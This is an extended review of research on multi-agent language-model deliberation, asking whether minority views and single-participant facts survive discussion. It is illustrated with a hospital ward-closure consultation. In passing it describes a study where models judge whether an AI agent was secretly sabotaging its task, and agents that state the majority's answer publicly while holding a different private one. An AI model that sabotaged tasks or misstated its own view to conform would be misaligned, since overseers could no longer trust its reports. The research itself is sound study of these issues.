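Open discussion among AI agents usually reduces disagreement. When researchers replayed real group discussions with agents in place of the people, the agents mostly converged more than the people had. Agents also stop mentioning facts that matter to the decision. But in some experiments, the agents' texts or survey answers became more varied as they talked. These results conflict less than they seem to because some researchers counted positions or facts, while others measured the distance between texts or answers. Most of these researchers gave their agents invented roles instead of real people's comments.

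### The case for letting agents argue

Pesare, Hose and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems*, propose using several agents instead of a lone summariser, which could favour common views or its own leanings. Each agent takes a different position and writes directly to all the others, and none is in charge.

In their example, a user asks for a summary of a climate summit. One agent stresses energy autonomy, another climate action, and a third the concerns of developing countries. A "consensus metric" measures how far apart they are and determines when the system stops. If the agents get stuck or polarise, the system nudges them towards compromise. If they still disagree, the user receives each agent's position and an account of what divides them.

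Pesare and colleagues present the design as a vision for future work and did not test it. It could protect views that a designer expects. The hospital could create agents for closure, opposition and delay, but nobody would think to create one for the cold store. Giving each of the hundred respondents an agent would solve that problem, but then 4,950 pairs of agents would have to read each other's messages in every round. The nudge towards compromise could also remove the disagreement the design is meant to protect. Its most useful feature may be the final account of what divides the agents, but a model could write one from the comments without any discussion.

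### Facts that nobody repeats

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of discussion preserves facts. They used 1,044 news stories and 710 personal dilemmas from Reddit on which human judges had disagreed. GPT-5 split each case into short facts and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judged the case. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position, yes or no, on a question such as "Is the author wrong?" The agents then exchanged messages for three rounds.

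Before the discussion, the agents' statements together contained nearly all the critical facts. The table shows the share of critical facts that no agent mentioned in the third round, in groups where every agent read all the others' messages.

| Model | Critical facts lost, dilemmas | Critical facts lost, news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 3 | 23.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 21.7% | 28.3% |

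The paper's headline figure of 72% is its worst result. It comes from GPT-4.1 on news stories, in groups where each agent received messages from only some of the others. The other two models lost much less, but their losses were still growing in the third round.

Discussion caused most of GPT-4.1's loss of critical facts. When its agents wrote about the news stories three times without reading one another's messages, they lost only 19.2% of them.

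A fact counts as lost in this study if no agent repeats it in the latest round, even if it appears in an earlier message. An official would therefore need to read the earlier messages, not just the closing statements, to learn about the cold store. The label "critical" is also uncertain, since human checkers agreed with GPT-5's labels only about 77% of the time.

The measured losses for individual agents are even larger, at 60.5 to 84.8%, but they are harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues measure them with Jaccard similarity, so an agent's score also falls when it picks up new facts. If the pharmacist's agent starts with two facts and ends by stating both, plus two it learned from others, its score falls to 2/4 = 0.5, although it has forgotten nothing.

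The facts that disappeared tended to be slightly more specific than those that survived, averaging 2.33 against 2.73 on a scale from 1 (fine detail) to 5 (broad generalisation). A detail like the cold store would therefore be somewhat more likely to disappear. GPT-5 judged that the facts remaining after three rounds would give a misleading picture of the original case in 58.4% of the news stories and 64.5% of the dilemmas.

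Meanwhile, the agents' positions converged. Wan and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is highest when a group is evenly split and zero when everyone agrees:

entropy = −(share saying yes × log of that share + share saying no × log of that share)

With GPT-4.1, entropy fell from round to round. For scale, the entropy of a group of five agents, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0.67 when they split three to two and 0.50 when they split four to one. In 59 to 76% of cases, depending on the model and the type of case, the final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked alone. On a yes-or-no question, the two would match by chance about half the time, so the model's own opinion seems to explain some, but far from all, of the consensus.

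### Agents agree more readily than people

People also move closer together when they talk, so losing some disagreement does not by itself show that agents discuss badly. A better test would compare agents with people who started from the same positions.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used AI agents to replay the online discussions of 100 groups about a logic puzzle. Participants see four cards, such as E, K, 4 and 7, and choose which ones they need to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct answer in this example is E and 7. Shao created one agent for each participant and gave it that person's answer from before the discussion. The agents ran on one DeepSeek model in a chat mode and in a reasoning mode, where the model works through a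 problem before it answers.

The share of human groups that reached full agreement ranges from 24% to 57% depending on the scoring, partly because about a fifth of the people never posted a message. Among the 45 groups in which everyone spoke, 51.1% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the chat groups and 95.6% of the reasoning groups. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but a separate comparison based on the answers people submitted gave almost the same gaps.

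Agreement was also a poor sign of accuracy. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern", to stop the model from recognising a famous puzzle, 98.7% of the reasoning groups still agreed, and in 74% of the groups everyone settled on the same wrong answer. Withheld dissent may contribute to such errors. In the model from *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), it stops a group from overturning a mistaken majority.

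Unlike a logic puzzle, a question about closing a ward has no correct answer. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) studied disputed topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. The researchers recruited 2,832 people in the United States, put them in groups of four and kept the 697 groups in which everyone finished and stayed on topic. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 6, explained why, and then exchanged posts and chat messages with each of the other three in turn. The researchers created an agent for each participant in a set of test groups and gave it that person's demographic details, opening rating, written reasons and first post. Seven models then continued the discussions.

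The agents' opinions converged strongly compared with those of the people they represented. This evidence is the closest to a consultation because the agents started with real opinions and the reasons for them.

Shao's small test on a disputed topic gave the opposite result. Twenty people in a Japanese classroom discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring, and those with and without experience of job hunting started far apart. The people closed most of that gap, while their agents typically closed only about a third as much. Chuang and colleagues' study deserves far more weight because it is much larger, but excess agreement may depend on the topic, the model and the instructions.

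### Groups that start out alike

Agents that show little diversity after a discussion may have lost their differences while talking, or they may have had few to begin with.

The clearest evidence that agents start out similar comes from DelibSim, a simulator introduced in *Can LLMs deliberate?*. The paper reports 1,980 five-agent simulations on twelve topics from real citizens' assemblies, using models that included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Every agent twice completed the survey that the assembly's members had taken, rating arguments about the topic and ranking possible policies. In two thirds of the simulations, the agents discussed the topic for two rounds between the surveys, while the rest had no discussion.

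The paper's abstract gives "perspective diversity" as 6.5 for models and 18.8 for people. These figures are easy to mistake for numbers of perspectives. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, explains that they are average distances between survey answers:

diversity = average, over all pairs of participants, of the distance between their answers

Suppose a survey has two questions and three people answer (0, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 4). The distances between their answers are 5, 4 and 3, so the group's diversity is 4.

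| Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.78 | 17.57 |
| Agents with a basic prompt | 6.56 | 6.93 |
| Agents told about the norms of good deliberation | 6.51 | 6.77 |

During discussion, the people's answers moved slightly closer together and the agents' moved slightly further apart. Afterwards, the people's answers were still about two and a half times as far apart as the agents'. Discussion hardly reduced the agents' diversity because their answers differed little to begin with. Most groups consisted of five copies of one model with identical instructions, so the agents had little reason to answer differently. Groups that mixed models from different companies started at about 9.5, roughly half the human figure.

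According to Flechtner, the agents acknowledged one another and built elaborate policies together, but rarely defended incompatible positions. A reader of the transcripts might not notice this. The agents scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automatic measure of justification, respect and engagement with others, while people in a European deliberative event scored 2.98.

Better instructions can make agents differ more at the start of a discussion. In a pilot with 60 discussions, Flechtner sorted real assembly members' answers into five clusters per topic and gave each agent a description of one cluster's values. Diversity before the discussion rose to 27.7, well above the human figure. As the agents talked, they came to agree more about the arguments, but their policy preferences stayed as far apart as before. The human participants had converged on both, and more on policies than on arguments.

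Flechtner treats the agents' pattern as a failure. His standard is the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which is high when people who agree about the arguments also agree about policies, and people who disagree about one disagree to the same extent about the other:

DRI = 1 − 2 × the average gap, over all pairs, between agreement on arguments and agreement on policies

Agreement on arguments and agreement on policies are both measured as correlations. If two board members' ratings of the arguments have a correlation of 0.1 and their policy rankings have a correlation of 0, the gap is 0.1 and their score is 0.8, even though they agree on almost nothing. The index rose by 0.099 in the human assemblies and by 0.029 among agents told about deliberative norms, but it did not improve in the pilot. The pilot's agents still preferred different policies after talking, which could encourage someone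 who wants a record of disagreement, but the pilot covered only three topics and two models.

Shao's puzzle study separates the two causes more directly because it includes a condition in which the agents could not see one another's messages. In that condition, only 31% of the chat groups ended in full agreement, compared with 87% when the agents could read the messages, so discussion caused most of the convergence. Among the reasoning groups, 91% agreed without seeing any messages. Most of those agents had dropped the answers they were given and solved the puzzle themselves. Changing the rules of discussion could help preserve disagreement among the chat agents, but the reasoning agents would first need to keep the views they were given.

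### More variety and less disagreement at the same time

DelibSim's agents moved apart as they talked, while the other studies found convergence. Both findings may hold, because texts and survey answers can become more varied while positions become more alike.

Suppose five agents discuss whether to close the hospital ward. Three start in favour, one is opposed, and one wants to wait because of the cold store. By the last round, all five support closure, but one writes about retraining staff, another about patient transport and a third about reusing the building. Counting positions would show complete agreement, and checking for the original facts would show that the cold store is missing. A measure of distance between texts might still show more variety than before, but that variety would come from details the agents added, not from anything the hundred respondents wrote.

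Flechtner's description of the transcripts fits this example. When agents appeared to diverge, they were usually developing different aspects of a position they shared.

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in groups of agents discussing ideas for research proposals. Within a session, the group settled on a general direction while its ideas spread out around that direction. But across 50 separate sessions on each topic, some kinds of group kept producing similar proposals. A hospital could likewise read one lively discussion and not realise that further sessions would have led to much the same report.

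Discussion can also bring out opinions that a single answer does not. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) gave seven models 100 open questions from real chatbot users and had them answer as invented characters. A program extracted each opinion from the answers and measured the average distance between the opinions' embeddings. With the same five characters, discussion produced more widely spread opinions than single answers did.

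However, the characters increased the variety of opinions less in discussion. Yao compared detailed characters with no characters and counted the distinct types of opinion, adjusting for the number of opinions. Detailed characters raised the count by 46% in single answers, by 82% when each character answered alone over three rounds of neutral follow-up questions, and by 15% in discussion. The discussions used five characters and the other two methods used 20, which may explain part of the gap. Yao attributes the smaller increase to agents reading one another's messages and adopting a common way of framing the question.

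| Study | What the agents started with | What it measured | Change during discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Assigned facts and positions | Facts still mentioned, yes-or-no positions | Both fell |
| Shao, puzzle | Real people's answers | Identical final answers | Agreement rose more than among people |
| Chuang and colleagues | Real people's opinions and reasons | Ratings and positions in posts | Converged more than people |
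| Flechtner, main study | A topic, but no character | Distance between survey answers | Rose slightly from a low level |
| Chen and colleagues | Invented research roles | Distance between proposals | Rose within a session |
| Yao | Invented characters | Distance between opinions | More spread than single answers |

The first three rows matter most to the hospital because they concern what happens to positions and facts that agents bring into a discussion. Only the studies by Shao and by Chuang and colleagues gave each agent a real person's starting view, and neither used comments from a consultation. The distance measures are more useful to someone who wants new ideas, and Chen and colleagues do not assume that their findings apply to other tasks.

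### Telling agents to disagree

One possible remedy is to tell the agents to look for disagreement. Yao tested this with five characters played by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All versions used the same opening statements and differed only in the instruction for the next two rounds.

| Instruction | Opinions per question | Average distance | Types of opinion, adjusted for number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the discussion | 71.7 | 0.723 | 57.3 |
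| Seek agreement | 94.6 | 0.690 | 45.9 |
| Bring out disagreements | 120.4 | 0.716 | 56.9 |
| Cover more ground | 79.6 | 0.680 | 57.1 |

None of the three special instructions increased the spread of opinions. Telling agents to seek agreement reduced it, as one would expect, but telling them to cover new ground reduced it even more. Yao suggests that agents respond to what is already in the discussion. An agent told to disagree rebuts a point someone has made, and one told to cover new ground adds conditions and exceptions to existing points. Neither instruction would lead an agent to mention a cold store it knows nothing about.

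The adjusted figures may understate the effect of the instruction to disagree. Yao compared equal numbers of opinions from each version, which fairly measures variety per opinion. But the instruction to disagree produced 68% more opinions than the neutral one, so its full transcript could still contain more types of opinion, which would matter to a consultation team that wants a complete list. The test also covered only one model, and the characters were not defending any real person's views.

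Instructions may do more to preserve positions than to create new ones. When Shao told agents to reason from their assigned answer and defend it, full agreement fell from 98.7% to 81.7% in chat mode and from 100% to 96% in reasoning mode. Repeating the assigned answer at every turn did not reduce agreement further. In Wan and colleagues' study, a "stubborn" character kept positions much further apart than the default did, but hardly changed how many facts survived. A stubborn agent representing the pharmacist might therefore keep calling for delay without saying why.

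### Structures that keep agents apart

Which agents take part, and which of them read each other's contributions, may matter more than how their instructions are worded. Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of group using the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different ideas in a collection. For example, ten copies of one idea score 1, and ten completely different ideas score 10.

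Groups of early-career researchers with no leader scored 8.08 for variety, while groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65. Groups led by a senior expert scored about as low as the experts from different fields. Seniority alone does not explain the results, because senior characters produced more variety than junior ones when everyone discussed as equals. Chen and colleagues attribute the low variety to the combination of expertise and hierarchy. A model judge rated the expert groups' proposals slightly higher for quality, though (8.50 out of 10, against 7.88).

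Adding agents helped little. As groups grew from three members to seven, the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. The total therefore rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3, a gain of about 0.2 new ideas from four extra agents.

Two changes to the procedure did help. Discussions started with the most varied ideas when agents wrote down their own before reading anyone else's, and agents kept criticising one another for longer when they worked in subgroups. The hospital could use both methods, but if the subgroups were random, the pharmacist's agent would again reach only a few of the others.

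Training may also help preserve disagreement. Chuang and colleagues trained three small models on real conversations from their study and tested them on new groups and new topics. The trained agents converged less and came closer to the people they represented, though their opinions still changed in different ways from those people's. A hospital would find it hard to do this training itself and might need a company that supplies agents for consultations to do it.

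The evidence for mixing models is weaker than it looks. In Wan and colleagues' news discussions, groups combining GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of critical facts, while groups of three GPT versions kept 35.7%. However, Gemini and Qwen kept far more facts than GPT-4.1 in single-model groups. The three models' single-model results average 56%, so most of the mixed groups' advantage could come from including better models. The GPT groups also included GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is much older.

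Wan and colleagues suggest that agents could keep a shared ledger of evidence, track caveats explicitly and check the facts before declaring a consensus, but they did not test these ideas. Their results support a simpler precaution. The agents' opening statements contained nearly all the critical facts, so whoever writes the final report should read those as well as the closing statements. The writer would then see the cold store mentioned even if every agent had later dropped it.

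The writer could still leave it out, and *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* gives some reason to expect that a model would. None of these experiments compared a report based on agents' discussion with a direct summary of the same people's comments. The hospital could produce both from its hundred replies, then ask the twenty opponents, the nine who wanted a delay and the pharmacist which one states their view and reasons.

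## Does knowledge that only one participant has survive discussion?

Knowledge that only one participant has often doesn't survive discussion, whether among people or AI agents. Groups in open discussion keep returning to what everyone already knows, and a fact that only one member knows may never come up. AI agents did much better when a rule required them to state their facts first. Most of the evidence comes from tests with a right answer, so it applies better to a fact like the pharmacist's than to an opinion like the request for a delay.

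### Decisions that need everyone's facts

Psychologists study this problem with a task called a hidden profile. The facts that every member knows favour one option, but all the group's facts together favour another. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, illustrate the idea with three people choosing between options A and B. Seven facts favour A, four favour B, and all are equally convincing.

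| | Facts for A | Facts for B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each person knows | 3 (1 shared, 2 private) | 4 (all shared) | B |
| What the group knows together | 7 | 4 | A |

Each person would choose B alone. If all three mentioned their private facts, they would see that A is better.

In the experiment, students in groups of four chose between three invented candidates for student president. One candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member read everything, 83% of the groups chose the strongest candidate. When each member read only two of that candidate's eight good points, 18% of the groups did, although the students knew the others might have different information. Discussion did not correct the mistake. In the groups where every member's facts favoured the same weaker candidate, support for that candidate rose from 61% before the discussion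 to 75% afterwards.

Stasser and Titus give two reasons why a fact that only one member knows is less likely to come up in discussion. First, a fact that more members know has more chances to be mentioned. If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Second, people argue for the option they already prefer and leave out facts against it.

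Repeating shared facts also seems to do little good. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They talked more about what they all knew than about what only one of them knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much private information they discussed. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis that found the same imbalance towards shared information across many such experiments.

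The pharmacist's comment fits this pattern. The ward's cost, which everyone knows, favours closing the ward now, but given what only the pharmacist knows, it is better to wait until the medicines have somewhere to go. The pharmacist may not realise that nobody else knows this, because someone who uses the cold store every day could easily assume that the board has planned for it.

### AI agents fail to bring out their facts

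Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a test for AI agents made up of 65 hidden profiles. In one task, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency: a hill, a town beyond a tunnel or a city across a bridge. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails up the hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a fire has blocked the truck. The right choice is the hill, which also has a driveway. The agents aren't told that their information differs.

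Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. Discussion raised accuracy by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not raise it for GPT-5 Nano. Models that reasoned better alone were not reliably better in groups. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

People had the same difficulty to a lesser degree. On three of the tasks, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had every fact. It raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% for agents that had every fact. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap to full-information accuracy for people and 31% for the agents.

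To find out where the agents went wrong, Li and colleagues changed the procedure on 18 tasks.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives one or two relevant facts and a reason against the leading option, then all decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent first states everything it knows | 92.6% | 98.2% |

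The agents could use the facts once they had them, but they did not share them. A summary of each round helped GPT-4.1 only a little, since a summariser cannot include a fact that nobody has mentioned. Prompting GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information was also less effective than a fixed procedure, and they reached only 46.7% on the three tasks tested.

Li and colleagues also report that larger groups do worse, with the gain from discussion falling from 35 percentage points with three agents to less than one with seven. But each group size was tested on different tasks, with only five tasks for each of the larger sizes, and groups of six gained more than groups of five. The results are therefore weak evidence that a consultation with a hundred delegates would do worse still, although it might well.

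These findings favour direct summarisation in one respect, because the hospital already has its hundred replies in writing and a summarising model reads about the cold store without anyone having to raise it. The model is in a similar position to the agents that state everything first, although condensing a hundred replies is harder than choosing an option based on about a dozen facts. An open agent discussion could gain the same advantage by starting with every original comment.

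### When dissenters go along with the majority

An agent may also reach a different answer from the others and then publicly give theirs. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* models this mathematically. In each round, every agent has a private answer and sees the public answers of the others. Four things can happen:

- **Withholding.** An agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway, with probability c.
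- **Internalising.** An agent that has done this also adopts the answer privately, with probability a.
- **Reconsidering.** An agent that states its own answer may think again, and is more likely to do so when more of the others disagree.
- **Correcting.** An agent that thinks again usually arrives at the correct answer.

The net correction rate, g, combines the last two:

g = reconsideration rate × (2 × chance of arriving at the correct answer − 1)

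If the reconsideration rate is 0.5 and agents that reconsider are right 80% of the time, g is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If reconsidering is no more accurate than a coin toss, g is zero.

Now suppose that nearly everyone in the group is wrong. The few agents with the correct answer gain ground only if the corrections prompted by open dissent outweigh the losses from internalising:

(1 − c) × g > c × a

Solving for c gives the critical rate of withholding:

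c* = g / (g + a)

With g = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the critical rate is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

| Share of dissenters who withhold | Correction, (1 − c) × g | Internalising, c × a | Correct minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.10 | Grows |
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.12 | Stays the same |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.14 | Shrinks |

Discussion can therefore overturn a wrong initial majority only if fewer than 60% of dissenters hide their view. This threshold depends heavily on how readily agents internalise. If a were 0.6 instead of 0.2, the threshold would be 0.3/0.9, or about 33%.

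The researchers tested nine models, mostly on a hidden profile about hiring. Five agents compared two candidates, and each could reveal one private finding per round for three rounds. The researchers also asked each agent separately for its own choice and never showed the answer to the other agents. Teams gained less from discussion the further their withholding rose above their own critical rate. The same relationship appeared on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnoses, but was unclear on questions whose answers were spread across several documents. The gains were large on HiddenBench and small on the other two. The paper plots the gains but doesn't list exact figures.

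A follow-up with four models gave more direct evidence. When the researchers replaced every agent's public answer with the majority's, the gain nearly disappeared. When they published every agent's private answer instead, the gain rose only for GPT-4o mini, because the other three models already gave the same answer in public and in private. Instructing agents to answer honestly, even when everyone else disagreed, reduced withholding and increased the gain. The hospital could add this instruction to its prompt in one sentence.

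Turning reasoning off, or down in the one model that only allowed a lower setting, increased the gain in all six models compared. With reasoning on, the models corrected fewer mistakes and internalised the majority's answer at least as often. Reasoning models also tended to reveal findings that supported their own answer and withhold the rest, much like the people in Stasser and Titus's account. GPT-4o mini revealed more of the decisive evidence but used it less well. A capable delegate that had concluded the ward should close might therefore never mention the cold store.

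The threshold is less well supported than the general pattern. An agent counts as withholding whenever it moves to the majority's answer, even if good evidence persuaded it. In most settings, the records did not support the model's assumption that agents reconsider in proportion to the dissent they see. The model also underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong start, because it tracks answers but not facts. Teams recovered when private findings reached the rest of the team, and the board would have to learn about the cold store in the same way.

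Sustained opposition can sway even an agent that would answer correctly alone. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the opinions of five peers, some of whom were instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such peers, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three. Longer arguments and more capable opponents also reduced accuracy more. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are now old. In a consultation, the other delegates would be sincere, but most of them would still be arguing from cost without knowing about the cold store.

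### Discussion improves some answers

Other research finds that AI agents benefit from talking. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, used three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model first answered alone. The three then exchanged messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds, trying to agree. They did this for four kinds of question:

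- how many discs were in a photographed jar
- whether reviewers had accepted or rejected a research paper
- whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its task
- which teams would win at the 2026 football World Cup

In all four, the agreed answers were more accurate than the average of the same models' separate answers. For the jars, the average squared error (on a logarithmic scale) fell by 16%, from 0.195 to 0.164. On the football questions, the groups' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a betting market, although only the market had recent news.

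The benefit of discussion depended on having different models in the group. Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion on either of the two tasks where they were tested. But the best single model beat the mixed group on three of the four tasks. The best model was Google's on the jar and football tasks and Anthropic's on the paper task, so nobody could have known in advance which one to trust.

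These results are compatible with the failures on HiddenBench. All three models saw the same photograph or paper, so no model had a fact that the others lacked. Discussion helped them correct one another's judgement of shared evidence. A hospital could use such a group to check a calculation of the ward's costs, but these results are no reason to think the group would discover the cold store.

### Accuracy is not representation

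After the discussion about sabotage, each model privately rated the case again. In 417 of 447 ratings, the model gave exactly the number the group had agreed on. This is a success if there is a right answer and the group has moved towards it, but in a consultation it could mean that a minority view has disappeared.

Suppose three agents give the numbers 9, 8 and 1, then agree on 8. If they are estimating the number of discs in a jar that holds 8, discussion has improved on their average of 6. If the numbers show how strongly three people support closing the ward, the board would wrongly conclude from the agreement that all three are in favour, because the person who answered 1 was stating a view, not making an error that the others could correct.

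By the "best" candidate, Stasser and Titus meant only the one that the group's combined information supported. They noted that many group decisions have no accepted standard of correctness. For example, two people can know every fact about the ward and still disagree about how much local care is worth.

Accuracy is also an indirect test of whether facts survive. A HiddenBench group that chooses the hill is scored as correct even if its last messages never mention the dam. Similarly, agents could correctly advise the hospital to wait without telling the board why. A group can also list every fact and then choose badly. For a consultation, this second outcome may be more useful, since the board makes the decision itself.

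### Following individual claims

*Beyond Final Outcomes* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by following claims instead of scoring answers. Five GPT-4o mini agents discussed 40 short news cases, and other models split the agents' messages into claims and matched them, much as PluralEval does. The researchers compared free discussion with pooling, in which every agent repeatedly receives the whole group's contributions, and with a relay, in which contributions pass from agent to agent along separate paths. They ran pooling and the relay each with and without extra rules about what the agents should contribute.

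The pooling figures below are averages over three methods. Agreement is higher when agents make the same claims and take the same view of them.

| Procedure | Agreement | Distinct claims | Share of the original story each agent kept | How long new claims lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 0.37 | 13.5 | 0.71 | 1.52 |
| Pooling | 0.50 | 10.6 | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Pooling with extra rules | 0.28 | 14.9 | 0.56 | 1.42 |
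| Relay | 0.30 | 14.3 | 0.75 | 1.98 |
| Relay with extra rules | 0.17 | 18.2 | 0.69 | 1.66 |

Pooling produced more agreement and fewer distinct claims. In the relay, new claims lasted longest, but fewer agents shared them. If the pharmacist's delegate started one of the paths, mention of the cold store might survive on that path while most of the other agents never heard of it. The final report would include it only if the writer read every path to the end.

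The extra rules increased the number of distinct claims but reduced how much of the original story the agents kept. Jiang and colleagues suggest that new details took up limited space that could have gone to the old ones. A consultation team that tells agents to contribute something new could therefore lose some of what respondents wrote.

All five agents had read the same story, so this was not a hidden-profile task. The share of the story kept is also an average over agents, so it cannot show whether the whole group lost a particular fact, as happened with many critical facts in Wan and colleagues' discussions.

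### Does a vote remove errors or expertise?

Some systems let agents vote on which comments to keep. *Discuss More, Comment Less* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents RoundtableReview, in which six AI reviewers with different roles assess a research paper. Each writes up to three comments and then judges everyone else's. The system discards any comment that at least three of the other five reviewers oppose. The reviewers can revise the surviving comments before a weighted vote, and a chair turns the winners into three to six recommendations.

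Such a vote works well if the peers can judge the comment for themselves. If each of five peers independently has a 70% chance of being right about it, the majority will be right 84% of the time. The calculation doesn't apply to specialised contributions, because the peers can't tell whether they are true. Suppose a hospital pharmacist says correctly that the ward has the only cold store, another delegate says wrongly that it has the only scanner, and nobody else knows about either. If each peer has a 60% chance of opposing any unfamiliar claim, the vote will remove the true comment as often as the false one, 68% of the time.

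RoundtableReview's design has this weakness, because a comment may depend on documents that only its author has seen. The technical reviewer looks up software projects and the industry reviewer looks up patents, but their peers receive only the comment and its author's role. All six roles also run on the same model, which makes them more likely to share mistakes. Some roles have more weight than others, but a comment from the technical reviewer still needs the support of at least three of the five peers.

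Each reviewer must also oppose at least three comments, however good the comments are. If all six reviewers wrote three comments each, there would be 18 comments and at least 18 objections. If three objections fell on each of six comments, those six could be eliminated even if all 18 comments were correct.

Model judges preferred papers revised with RoundtableReview's advice to the originals in 87.5 to 97.5% of comparisons. A version without discussion had win rates only 0 to 7.5 percentage points lower, so most of that success does not depend on the discussion. The discussion also does not explain why the system gives so few recommendations. The full system gave about 4.2 per paper and the version without discussion about 4.5, while the rival systems gave 12.7 to 17.6. The chair's limit of six probably accounts for most of the difference from the rival systems.

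Zhou and colleagues do not report whether the discarded comments were correct. To find out, they could plant specialist comments, some true and some false, and count how many of each the vote removes. A consultation team does not need a vote on claims of fact; the hospital, for example, could ask its pharmacy where else the medicines could go.

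## Should the result be one agreed text or several?

Requiring a single agreed text probably causes some of the loss of minority and specialised voices. A list of statements can include one for a sizeable minority, while a consensus statement need not represent that minority at all. But the rules for choosing the statements depend on how many people hold each view, so they don't guarantee a place for the nine respondents who want a delay or for the pharmacist.

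### What one text is good for

Some decisions need a single text. Tessler and colleagues give the example of the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. In the early 2000s, critics asked whether the system was unfair to older people and whether it took enough account of medical urgency. Public consultations and many rounds of feedback led, after 20 years, to a new formula that weighs ten factors. A transplant service cannot rank the same patients by several formulas, and a law or a treaty needs one wording.

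Working on one text also gives people a reason to deal with objections. If the hospital's statement needs the support of the twenty opponents, the seventy have to consider what would make closure acceptable to the twenty. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the minority's weight in the text rose after critiques. If each side can write its own statement, nobody has to look for a plan that both could accept.

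But an agreed text can hide a dispute from the people who have to decide. Suppose all hundred respondents accept the sentence "The ward should close only when patients will not suffer." The seventy may think this allows closure next month, while the twenty think it rules out closure for years. The board would discover the disagreement only after acting on the sentence. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, raise the possibility that when models write statements to win wide support, people approve of them because they are vague enough to obscure disagreement. Dong and colleagues found no sign that ambiguous proposals attract broader support, so high approval does not show whether a text is vague.

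Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a group has no single will to find and express in a text, and that any account of what the group wants depends partly on the procedure that produced it. They would have a model report a minimal area of agreement alongside the irreconcilable tensions, with the reasons and emotions behind people's views. A board could then use the report as guidance rather than as an instruction.

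### One statement for every n/k people

The main alternative to a single text is a slate, a short list of statements that together represent a group. Fish, Gölz and colleagues developed a method for writing one in *Generative Social Choice*. As Lazar and Manuali describe it, participants write statements, say which ones they prefer and answer further questions about their values. GPT-4 uses this material to propose new statements and predict what each participant would think of them. In a test on abortion policy, 84% of participants said the statement the method assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

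The method takes its idea of fairness from proportional elections. If a slate has k statements for n people, each statement should serve about n/k of them. Any group of at least that size whose members share a view therefore has a claim to a statement. The hospital case has 100 people, so the threshold is 20 for a slate of five statements and 10 for a slate of ten.

| Group | People | Statements it could claim, k = 5 | Statements it could claim, k = 10 |
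|---|---|---|---|
| Close the ward | 70 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Keep it open | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Delay the decision | 9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Pharmacist | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The twenty opponents are guaranteed a place on the slate, which they would not have in a consensus statement. The group of nine falls well short of the threshold with five statements and misses it by one person with ten. It would need a slate of twelve, where the threshold is 8.3 people. The pharmacist would need a slate of a hundred, as long as the original set of replies.

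With ten statements, the pharmacist could in principle join the nine to form a group of ten. They might all support a statement that the hospital should wait until it has planned the move. But they might be equally satisfied with "the hospital should wait", which does not mention the cold store.

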